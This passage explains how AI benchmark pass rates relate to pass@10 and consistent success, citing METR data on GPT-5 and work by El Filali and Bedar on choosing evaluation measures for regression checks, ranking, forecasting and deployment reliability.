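The benchmark pass rate, Q, doesn't determine either measure. These three invented models all have Q = 50%.

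| Pass rates across problems | pass@10 | All 10 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every problem | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 100% on a third, 50% on a third, 0% on a third | 67% | 33% |
| 100% on half, 0% on half | 50% | 50% |

Real agents seem closest to the second pattern. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, every attempt had the same result. They would have expected about 60% if attempts were independent and success depended only on how long a task takes people.

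Tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon can therefore have different success rates. A user may be able to find out which ones the model handles reliably, and retrying the others will often fail.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) distinguish three reasons for testing a model: to check that a change hasn't broken anything, to rank models, and to find out what the field can do. They argue that much of the confusion about benchmarks comes from treating these reasons as the same.

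The log pass rate is the best of these measures for early warning, provided that evaluators take enough samples and inspect the rare passes. The measure also needs hard problems. El Filali and Bedar recommend that leading models start at 0.1% to 10% on a new benchmark, which leaves plenty of room for progress on a log scale.

A forecaster should choose the scale that has best predicted results for held-out models, and do so before the next result arrives. If two scales have predicted about equally well, publishing both forecasts is better than picking the one with the straighter line. In the example above, that would mean forecasting between 10% and 50% after one more step in compute.

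A company needs to know how often a model fails on the actual task before deploying it. El Filali and Bedar point out that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is high. It takes about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. METR usually runs each task six times, and an agent with a true pass rate of only 90% would pass all six runs 53% of the time.

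ln p is a poor choice for comparing leading models because it barely changes when pass rates are high. The Epoch index and METR's horizon are better, as long as the comparison includes their confidence intervals. Log-odds magnify small differences between high scores, but also magnify the noise. If two models score 95% and 97% on 500 problems, they fail 25 and 15 of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Only harder problems or more attempts can show which model is better.
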